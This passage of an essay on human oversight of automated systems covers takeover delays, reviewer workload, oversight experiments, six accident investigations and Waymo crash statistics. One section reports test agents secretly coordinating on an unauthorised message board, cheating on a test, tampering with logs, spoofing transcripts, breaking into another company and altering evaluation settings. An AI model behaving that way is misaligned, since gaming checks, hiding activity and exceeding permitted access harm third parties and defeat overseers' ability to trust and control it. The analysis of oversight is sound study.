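A car travelling at 30 metres a second, or 108 kilometres an hour, covers 90 metres in three seconds. Braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, it needs another 30² / (2 × 8) ≈ 56 metres to stop. A driver who takes three seconds to start braking needs a warning about 146 metres before the obstacle.

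Suppose the warning comes when a stopped lorry is 100 metres away. By the time the driver brakes, only 10 metres remain, and the car hits the lorry at about 98 kilometres an hour. A driver who was steering and watching the road might brake after one second and stop in 86 metres, 14 metres short of the lorry. Both drivers have the same brakes and the same view, so the two extra seconds of delay cause the collision, which would probably be fatal.

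Three seconds may also be optimistic, because many of the studies measured the time from an alert, and a system that fails to detect a lorry cannot sound an alert about it. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which the simulated car's perception failed silently during every automated drive, in a situation involving a motorcycle, and the driver had to notice and intervene. The participants were told beforehand that the automation was still in development and might lead to collisions, a warning that an owner whose car has driven faultlessly for a year does not get before each drive.

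*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports mixed evidence on how inattentive drivers become when they are supposed to be supervising. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the automation on, but others did not. The calculation does not depend on which studies are right, because even a careful supervisor, unlike someone already driving, has to realize that the car will not brake by itself.

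### Twenty seconds per action

Software agents can take too many actions for a supervisor to review, even if none of them is urgent. If an agent takes 1,200 actions an hour and a person needs 20 seconds to review each one, reviewing an hour of the agent's work takes about 6.7 hours.

One reviewer can handle 180 actions an hour. If the agent has to wait for approval, it works at 15% of its normal speed, which removes most of the reason for using it. If it does not wait, the reviewer falls behind and reaches the last action of the first hour 5 hours and 40 minutes after the agent took it. That may be soon enough if the agent was renaming files, but it is too late if the agent sent a confidential contract to the wrong company.

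The owner could hire seven reviewers, or have software select the riskiest 5% of actions for one person to check. That would leave 60 actions an hour, which take 20 minutes to review. But the software would select only the kinds of actions that somebody had thought to flag, so an action that is dangerous in a way nobody anticipated would probably go through without human review.

Real users faced with many requests have mostly approved them, as users of Anthropic's programming agent did with 97% of its requests. That rate is consistent with both very good and very poor supervision. If 30 of every 1,000 requests are bad, users who refuse exactly those 30 are supervising perfectly, while users who refuse 30 at random will stop about one bad request and approve the other 29. To tell these cases apart, a company would have to mix harmful requests in with ordinary ones, in a setting where approving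 them could do no damage, and count how many its users refused.

### Approving a single option

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when software helps supervisors by narrowing their choices. The 274 participants each watched ten 40-second videos of an autonomous delivery drone in flight. In each video, the drone had a problem, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and a sound signalled that the participant should take over. Ten seconds later, the video stopped, and the participant had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI left all six actions available to some participants and greyed out all but four, two or one for the others. In the final round, the drone crashed regardless of what the participant did.

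Participants with a single option made better and faster decisions than everyone else. They also felt less responsible for the crash, less knowledgeable, and less as though they had caused it. Neither accuracy nor felt responsibility differed significantly between participants with two options and those with six. People seem to have felt responsible as long as they had some real choice.

The participants with one option did not consider the drone's developer any more responsible than the other groups did. Some of the responsibility they no longer felt therefore did not shift to anyone who could be taken to court. This resembles the responsibility gap that philosophers debate, but it concerns how responsible people feel, and people can be to blame without feeling responsible.

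Participants rejected every option in fewer than 2% of 2,800 decisions. The paper's counts for the four groups add up to 50 rejections, while its discussion gives 44. Rejecting everything could not save the drone, so choosing one of the options was often reasonable, but many real supervisors are in the same position. They may officially have the power to refuse but have no better option to propose and only seven seconds to think of one. Faas and colleagues warn that such a supervisor can become a scapegoat, and say that choices of this kind should not satisfy the European Union's legal requirement for human oversight of high-risk AI.

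The gain in accuracy is less informative than it looks, because the simulated AI never removed the right answer in the nine rounds that counted towards accuracy. Every departure from its single recommendation was therefore a mistake. The experiment cannot show how often participants would have caught a bad recommendation, since they never received one in those rounds.

The change in felt responsibility also seems to appear in measures other than questionnaires. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes a French experiment in which people changed an aircraft's course in a simulator to avoid a conflict. They chose a heading, entered it and pressed a button, then estimated how long feedback took to appear. People tend to perceive this interval as shorter when they feel they caused the result. The estimates grew longer as the researchers automated more of the steps, so participants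 apparently felt less and less that they had caused the outcome.

### A human and an AI together

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments that compared a human and an AI working together with each working alone. On average, the combination did better than the human alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. People improved the result when they were better than the AI to begin with, and tended to make it worse when the AI was better.

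A supervisor can make an AI's results worse even if she catches half its mistakes. Suppose an AI makes 10 mistakes in 100 cases, and she corrects 5 of them but also wrongly overrides a tenth of the 90 correct answers. She fixes 5 answers and spoils 9, so the number of correct answers falls from 90 to 86.

In general, let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of errors that the supervisor catches, and *f* the share of correct actions that she wrongly overrides. She reduces the number of errors only if

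*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

If the machine errs once in 1,000 actions and the supervisor catches half of its errors, she improves its accuracy only if she wrongly overrides fewer than about 1 in 2,000 correct actions, and few people are that restrained. As AI systems improve, a supervisor who could once raise their accuracy may start to lower it, even if she is as good at her job as before.

But this counts every error equally, which the critics would not do. Let *H* be the harm she prevents by catching an error, and *D* the cost of wrongly stopping a correct action. She is then worth having if

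*c* × *e* × *H* > *f* × (1 − *e*) × *D*

With the same machine and a supervisor who wrongly stops 5% of correct actions, this holds if *H* is more than about 100 times *D*. A delivery robot rolling over someone's hand is far more than 100 times worse than groceries arriving a minute late, so this supervisor is still useful there. But when an aircraft is landing itself in fog, taking over wrongly could kill as many people as failing to take over, and the same supervisor would make the flight more dangerous.

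Supervision is therefore most valuable where a mistake would be terrible and stopping does little harm. This gives the critics a good reason to want humans in some high-stakes functions, even if the AI is more accurate on average, but not in all of them, because some cannot be stopped safely.

### Tasks with known answers

Laboratory experiments could underestimate or overestimate how well supervisors step in. The participants are often students or members of the public with a few minutes' training, and nobody gets hurt if they fail, so professionals with lives at risk might do better. But the failures come often enough for researchers to get results within an hour or two, and participants may know they are coming, while a real supervisor may wait years for one. No experiment of ordinary length can show how often a trained person would catch a failure that happens once in a career, though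 investigators have sometimes found out from accidents.

The experiments also measure something simpler than moral control. The experimenter knows in advance which box will expire, which malfunction the routine missed and which action saves the drone, and scores participants against those answers, but an unanticipated case has no such answer. The supervisor of a delivery robot that steers round a man on the pavement must notice him and also judge that he matters more than the delivery. An experiment on missed malfunctions tests only whether people notice. A supervisor who doesn't notice the man can't make that judgment, so poor laboratory results count against supervisors, but good results would not show that they judge well.

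### Consequences for the argument about full autonomy

These findings weaken the case for human supervision as a safeguard. A company that wants to use an autonomous system in a dangerous function may offer to have a person monitor it and stop it if something goes wrong. If errors develop within a second or two, or the person has been watching a nearly perfect system for months, she will probably intervene too late, and the main effect of employing her will be that the company can blame her for the failure.

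The same findings also strengthen a company's case for removing the supervisor. If she hardly ever prevents an accident, the system is almost as safe without her. A critic cannot easily argue both that supervisors are nearly useless and that society loses moral control when companies remove them.

The critic's best reply is that a driver already loses much of her moral control when she becomes the supervisor of an automated car, because she may not notice a child near the kerb until too late. She then has little control left to lose when the company later removes her. On this view, the machine should be compared with a person doing the task herself, who may not do better, since she also gets tired and drives too fast.

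Designers can also choose something between a human who does everything and one who only watches. The students did best when they set the strategy and the computer carried it out, and the pilots were more alert when they kept the decision to fire. Neither experiment proves much alone, but both suggest giving people a required part of the work instead of asking them to wait for something to go wrong. This works only when there is time for a person to act, so it could suit a planned air strike but not a defence against incoming missiles.

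Even a slow supervisor can be valuable if a machine is likely to repeat its mistake, though not if the harm comes from a single action, such as launching a missile. Suppose the agent that takes 1,200 actions an hour starts sending customers' medical records to the wrong addresses, and someone notices after ten minutes. She cannot recall the first 200 messages, but switching the agent off prevents another 1,000 in the rest of that hour.

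## Accident investigations in which an unforeseen case arose

In six incidents between 2003 and 2026, an automated system met a situation its designers had not prepared it for, or a person relying on such a system made a serious mistake. Official or independent investigators have published findings on five of them. The sixth is a missile strike on a school in Iran, and most public information about it comes from the press.

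### A rule about pulling over

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal stopped in front of a Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her at 35 kilometres an hour and fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, in the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the seconds that followed from two reports that Cruise commissioned.

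The taxi hit the woman at 30 kilometres an hour, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again. The software had mistaken the impact for a collision with the side of the car, and its rule after such a collision was to pull over out of traffic. The car dragged the woman for about six metres. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the car was already pulling over. It stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact because the software had detected a slipping wheel, though it had not detected that the woman's legs were causing the slip. If the software had not detected the slip, the car might have dragged her for 30 metres.

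Cruise's designers had decided that the car should clear the road after certain collisions, which usually helps other road users. Koopman thinks that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have influenced them. Nobody at Cruise had decided that a car should drive on with a person underneath it. The manoeuvre was also pointless in this case. Cruise explained in a statement that the car was already in the outermost lane but had failed to detect this because of a map error.

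The sequence was bizarre, and Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked the woman through it. But without foreseeing a hit-and-run in the next lane, the designers could have programmed the car to stay still after hitting something that might be a person, until a human had checked. Exponent, the engineering firm that Cruise hired, accepted that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Cruise later recalled the software in 950 cars. *Investigation* (2025), by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, quotes the company's assurance that a car with the new version would have remained stationary.

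People also failed, but too late to have caused the injury. A bystander called the emergency services, and there is no sign that Cruise did. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. Cruise played or tried to play the full video at those briefings but did not point out the dragging, and a poor internet connection probably disrupted the video in three of them. The firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and it interviewed no regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that the report also left out General Motors' internal discussions entirely.

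### One second without braking

On 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), contains the car's record of the ten seconds before the crash.

The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software labelled her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a vehicle again, and later as a bicycle. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated her as a new, stationary object. It never labelled her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

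The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, because the system produced false alarms and unnecessary hard braking is dangerous. The human operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car did not alert her when it began. When the second ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit, and the designers had decided that it should not brake hard merely to make a collision less severe. The car sounded an alert, began to plan a gentle slowdown and hit the woman at 63 kilometres an hour.

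The delay made a large difference. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second, about 22 metres from the point of impact. The hardest braking it allowed was 7 metres per second squared. If the car had braked that hard at once, its speed on reaching her would have been

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second,

or 29 kilometres an hour, which most pedestrians survive. The designers had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and with that limit the car would still have hit her at roughly 50.

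Uber's engineers deliberately chose the wait in advance. They had thought about sudden braking, weighed false alarms against real ones and relied on the operator to compensate for the delay. The missing provision for jaywalkers is harder to classify. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, operators had occasionally met people crossing in the middle of the road, and their training covered it. By a strict definition, people in the company had anticipated this case, but the software's design did not reflect what they knew.

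The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for about five of the last six seconds, looked up one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Drivers in takeover experiments need nearly three seconds on average, so even an attentive operator would have had little time to spare.

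The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but called it a typical effect of automation complacency, which Uber should have planned for. Uber recorded its operators on camera but rarely checked the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

### Forty-five minutes of trading

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million because of a program nobody had meant to run. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order on the incident, is part of a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

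The error took nine years to develop:

1. Knight's order-routing software split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. One of its functions, called Power Peg, had a counter that told it to stop once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers.
2. In 2005, programmers moved the counter to another part of the software. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.
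3. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched it on.
4. A technician copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth.

When the market opened, the eighth server received orders with the flag set to "yes". The server started Power Peg, whose check for when to stop no longer worked. Within 45 minutes, it had turned 212 customer orders into four million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Each of the four conditions was harmless without the others, and testers tend to miss such rare coincidences.

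Unlike the people watching the Cruise taxi, Knight's staff had time to act. At 8:01, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system began sending them e-mails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw an enormous position building up in one account. The technicians tried to find the cause while the system went on trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then started Power Peg too.

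The Knight Capital case fits Wiener's warning about operators who understand too late. Anyone could have disconnected the system in the first minute, but Knight had given its staff no guidance on when to do so, and they tried to diagnose the fault first.

An automatic stop would not have depended on anyone diagnosing the fault. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, counting both shares bought and shares sold. If they had built up evenly, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. To add a check at that limit, Knight needed to foresee only that the router might one day trade far too much, not that Power Peg would be revived.

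### A week on a message board

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor to investigate. The three worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reposts the start of METR's report.

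In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the contractor, Greenblatt (2026), reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately communicated on an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had found a general way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

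Their main motive seems to have been to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI had at first reported that the motive was to steal the solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

OpenAI had chosen the test and decided to keep the agents apart. Nobody had decided that they should attack another company, and no rule written for another purpose required them to. This is the clearest of the six cases in which nobody made the choice. Whether anyone should have foreseen the attack is disputed. By the time OpenAI disclosed the break-in, METR had documented dozens of other incidents of agents misbehaving at the major AI companies. California has sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*,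 Los Angeles Times, November 2026).

The overseers had days to intervene, but they missed the message board, where the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. At 20 seconds per message, a person would need about 390 hours, or nearly ten working weeks, to read them all. Investigators also found that 7% of the agent transcripts they examined were spoofed, so a supervisor who checked a sample might have seen nothing wrong.

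At least one agent concluded that another agent's activity was malicious and decided to take no part, according to a transcript quoted in a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Its refusal did not stop the hundreds of other agents, whereas a nurse who refuses to give an injection can prevent it. In the same discussion, a reader criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms on the investigators and called for the kind of access the NTSB has after a crash.

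On 19 July, after the week that METR examined, five agents built on the work of others to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers and change evaluation settings, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026).

### Patriot crews with a minute to decide

The Patriot is an American air defence system that detects incoming missiles by radar and shoots them down. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. According to a summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, the system had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as a missile that homes in on radars. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery he mistook for an enemy one.

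The Patriot's designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks, in which crews have no time to examine each target. The operating procedure was therefore largely automatic, and the army trained crews to trust the software. But in 30 days of war, the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties around them.

The designers' choice was reasonable for the war they expected, but it was dangerous in the actual war. If the batteries fired at nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, 18% of their targets were friendly, even though two aircraft out of 41,000 sorties is only about 0.005%. A crew that had learned to trust the software because it was rarely wrong about aircraft in general had much less reason to trust it when it reported a missile.

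The Patriot crews took part in the decisions to fire. According to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004), the crew had 60 seconds to decide whether the approaching dot was a returning bomber or an Iraqi missile. US Central Command concluded that they had fired in perceived self-defence and within their rules, and blamed the Tornado's faulty transponder, according to Aviation Week's *Aerospace Daily & Defense Report*. For the F/A-18, the AI Incident Database, which also reposts The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), describes a misclassification that killed the pilot "upon approval to fire".

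These crews had a minute, far longer than anyone had in San Francisco, but could do little with it. The Defense Science Board found that a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield, poorly linked to other radars that might have corrected the picture. A person who sees only what the software displays has little basis for disagreeing with it.

One of the main failures was in the system that identified friendly aircraft by radio. It had performed badly in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. The Board recommended giving operators more control. According to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16*, commanders had by then taken a step in that direction by barring crews from using the fully automatic mode.

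### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a girls' school in the town of Minab and killed more than a hundred children. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to a CNN report relayed by The Jerusalem Post in *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the results on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

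The explanation of the strike therefore depends on officials who spoke to reporters. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) relays a Bloomberg account citing officials involved in the unreleased review, who described flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. The headline goes further than the officials did, since they named AI as one of several contributing factors. PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) reports that American officials knew within hours that their own military was responsible. PressTV is an Iranian state broadcaster, but it attributes this claim to officials in the Pentagon's investigation.

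Newsweek's account adds that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, although many people may have been approving targets at the same time. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) reports that Palantir denies there is any evidence of a fault in its software. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in this strike (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, The Next Web, June 2026).

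These statements are compatible with the officials' account, since a program can work as designed on old information and a person can then approve what it proposes. If a human did approve the target, the system was not fully autonomous, and a rule requiring human approval would not have saved the children. Someone looking at an outdated picture cannot see that a building is full of pupils. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the person who approved the strike had time to check, or whether AI contributed more than the outdated intelligence did.

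### How the cases bear on the critics' premises

The Cruise crash is the best evidence for both of the critics' main premises. A rule fixed in advance governed a case that its designers had not considered, and nobody could have overruled it in a twentieth of a second. The Uber crash supports the claim about advance choices nearly as well, because a deliberate delay used up most of the time that remained. It is weaker evidence that people cannot intervene, since an attentive operator probably could have. It does show that a company cannot expect an operator to stay attentive just because it tells her to.

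At Knight and OpenAI, people had enough time to stop the system but did not understand what it was doing. This supports the claim about intervention in a different way, and suggests that quicker reactions alone would not have helped. The Patriot crews had a minute to decide, and they approved the mistake. Minab may be the clearest human failing of the six, if the press reports are right. Knight's unread e-mails and Uber's unchecked recordings were also human failings.

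In most of these cases, somebody had relevant knowledge. Uber's operators knew about jaywalkers, the American military knew that its identification system was unreliable, and Knight's own computers had sent 97 warnings. Thule is an exception, since the designers had apparently never thought of the moon. The six cases are therefore better evidence that designers did not anticipate something than that they could not have. This supports autonomous systems only modestly, because large organisations often fail to act on what some of their members know, and a limit on autonomy has to suit organisations as they are.

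A defender of autonomous systems can also point out that neither accident called for a better human supervisor. Cruise needed a rule to stay still and Knight needed an automatic limit, although both remedies work only where stopping is safe.

### What accident reports leave out

Six accidents cannot show how often autonomous systems fail. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail, and investigators normally start with a failure. Estimating a robotaxi crash rate, for instance, requires the distance the cars have driven as well as the number of crashes.

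Accident investigations miss lapses on trips that end safely. About 23 minutes before the crash, the Uber operator looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the stretch of road where the crash later happened, and nothing went wrong. If the trip had ended there, no investigator would have watched the recording. Suppose a company runs 10,000 test shifts, its operators watch videos during 3,000 of them, and one of those 3,000 ends in a death. The investigators will correctly report that the operator was distracted, but their report won't include the 2,999 other distracted shifts that ended safely.

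Even where a denominator exists, it may be the wrong one. NHTSA's closing note on Cruise mentions 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, of which five, or about 0.4%, were collisions. But Cruise identified the conflicts itself, and the list might leave out pedestrians the car never noticed. The 41,000 sorties over Iraq have a similar problem, because several batteries could have tracked one aircraft many times. The Defense Science Board put the number of possible observations in the millions.

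Disasters that automation prevents rarely get a report. The car in Tempe was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber had switched off to avoid interference between Volvo's radar and its own. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The braking prevented a collision in 17 and slowed the car to less than 16 kilometres an hour in the other three. If Uber had left that system on, she would probably have reached the other side of the road, and there would have been no long report and no way to prove that the braking had saved her life.

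The Patriot is an exception, because armies also review their successes. The Defense Science Board summary that discusses the three dead airmen also reports that the batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It counts eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

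Most disasters that people prevent also go unrecorded. Operators may have grabbed the wheel in time on many of Uber's 50,000 trips along that route. Accident records leave out the successes of both machines and their supervisors, so they make both look less reliable than they are. Nobody can tell from accidents alone which bias is larger.

### The six cases side by side

| Case | What was unforeseen | Choice made in advance | Time to intervene | What people did | Harm |
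|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | Very few missiles among 41,000 friendly sorties; the weak identification system was already known | Largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust it | About 60 seconds for the Tornado | Crews fired on friendly aircraft | Three airmen dead |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Old code revived on one of eight servers | Old code left in place; position limit not linked to a stop | 89 minutes of e-mails before the opening, then 45 minutes of trading | Ignored the e-mails, then made the fault worse | Loss of more than $460 million |
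| Uber, 2018 | A pedestrian away from a crosswalk, whom operators' training covered but the software did not | One-second wait before hard braking; no hard braking merely to soften a crash | 2 to 4 seconds for an attentive operator | Operator looked down until one second before impact | One pedestrian dead |
| Cruise, 2023 | A person trapped under the car after another car hit her | Pull over after certain collisions | About 0.05 seconds before the car moved again | Remote staff connected during the manoeuvre | Severe injuries, made worse by dragging |
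| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | Separated agents cooperating to attack another company | The test and the separation; nobody chose the attack | Several days | Overseers missed the message board | Break-in at another company |
| Minab, 2026 | Reportedly, that the target information was out of date | Reportedly, heavy reliance on AI in targeting | Not public | A human reportedly approved the target | More than 100 children dead |

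## The safety record of systems that run without an operator

Waymo's published figures on its driverless taxis are the best evidence against limiting full autonomy to low-stakes functions. Unlike accident reports, they include the miles driven without a crash. A car can kill, and nobody approves a robotaxi's steering or braking, yet Waymo's cars get into far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers do.

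### How Waymo compares its cars with people

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, mostly in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. It calculates that average human drivers covering the same distance in the same places would have had about 1,024 crashes that injured someone. Its cars had about 183, or 82% fewer. For crashes that caused a serious injury or death, the figures are about 58 for human drivers and 3 for Waymo. Waymo counts a crash regardless of who caused it or whether the injured person was inside its car.

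Waymo calculates the crash rate for human drivers from police records and mileage in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crowded streets have more crashes than quiet ones. It also raises the number of injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them are not reported to police.

Correcting for unreported crashes makes human drivers look worse, but Waymo's injury crash rate is lower even without the correction. If police records contain only 68% of injury crashes, the correction raises the human rate by 47%, from about 2.56 crashes per million miles to 3.77. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 74% lower than the uncorrected human rate.

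### What outside researchers found

The most useful check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. It dealt with the reporting problem by removing trivial robotaxi crashes rather than adding the human crashes that police never heard about. Federal rules had required companies to report even slight contact, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% met that standard, even counting the doubtful cases.

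| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Through June 2026 | 2021–2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Difference | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |

The two methods produce crash rates that differ by a factor of about 2.5, but the relative difference between Waymo's cars and human drivers is almost the same in both. Waymo's cars would still have 55% fewer injury crashes if Waymo's higher figure for them were compared with the IIHS's lower figure for people, though this would be unfair to Waymo because the two figures count different things.

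In the IIHS results, Waymo's overall rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% below the human rate, but it was only 35% below in San Francisco and slightly above in Austin, though on very few miles. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues did not have mileage broken down by speed limit, so they could not tell how much of the advantage came from driving on slower roads.

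Empty cars also make the safety record look better, because they have fewer people to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between driverless and human crashes. Waymo has a good answer for its own figures, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% less frequent.

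Jang's analysis covers every American operator because it compares types of crashes and so doesn't need mileage data. In the more serious rear-end collisions, other drivers ran into driverless cars about eight times as often as driverless cars ran into the vehicle ahead. Teoh and colleagues found that people ran into the back of Waymo's cars about 40% less often than into human-driven ones, although that estimate is imprecise. This is some evidence against the suspicion that driverless cars brake so abruptly that other drivers hit them.

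None of this work is fully independent, since the mileage comes from Waymo and the crash descriptions come from the companies. Jang used a language model to read the descriptions, and it recognised only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded damage showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. The wording apparently tends to make the company's car sound passive.

Waymo's rivals do not publish comparable mileage, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), so nobody can calculate their crash rates. *Speeding Toward the Future*, a page by the law firm Aitken Law, quotes David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, who argued that how safe driverless cars are probably depends on the trip and the company. He is clearly right about the company. The evidence supports the safety of Waymo's cars on city streets, and it would be a mistake to credit every driverless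 car with the same record.

The average human driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues caution that beating it does not make a car "safe". Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* cites the engineer Philip Koopman's estimate that unimpaired American drivers go about 200 million miles between deaths. The figure for all drivers is about 74 million. If sober driving also cut injury crashes by a little more than half, Waymo's injury-crash rate would still be well below that of sober drivers.

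### What the mileage can show about deaths

Waymo does not claim to have shown that its cars cause fewer deaths, because it has not driven far enough.

In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. Waymo had none in 50 million miles. At the human rate, one would expect about 1.1 fatal crashes in that distance, and the chance of having none would be about 33%. The absence of deaths in that study is therefore very little evidence that Waymo's cars have a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers.

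At the human rate, 271 million miles of driving would produce about six fatal crashes. Zero or one would be good evidence that driverless cars have a lower rate, but two would fall just short of the usual statistical standard. With numbers this small, a single crash that had little to do with the car's driving can change the conclusion. In the first fatal crash involving a driverless car, which NBC Bay Area reported in early 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo.

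*Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that a pedestrian died in Dallas in August 2026 after another vehicle threw them into the path of an empty Waymo. Cruise's staff had called a similar sequence an "insane hypothetical" less than three years earlier. A fleet that drives millions of miles a week can encounter a sequence again quite soon, even if no designer would expect to see it in a lifetime of driving.

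The serious-injury figures include deaths, and a fall from 58 serious-injury crashes to 3 would be surprising if the cars were not also preventing deaths. This evidence is indirect, but Waymo's fleet now drives about 200 million miles a year, so direct evidence on deaths may be only a year or two away.

### The freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three of them had driven into a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's statement that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions.

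Waymo had stopped its freeway rides after similar incidents in May and gradually brought them back from late July, with corrections meant to solve the problem. It then stopped them again in every city that had them, although Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* points out that the order covers only California. The restriction stays until Waymo can show its cars reliably detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards. By the end of November, the company had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

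The ban is consistent with the 82% figure, because Waymo and the IIHS compared driving only on ordinary streets. Nobody has published a comparable freeway record. The regulator was also right not to wait for an injury, because people on foot in a construction closure expect no traffic, and a car that enters one may do great harm even if the first few do none.

### One program in every car

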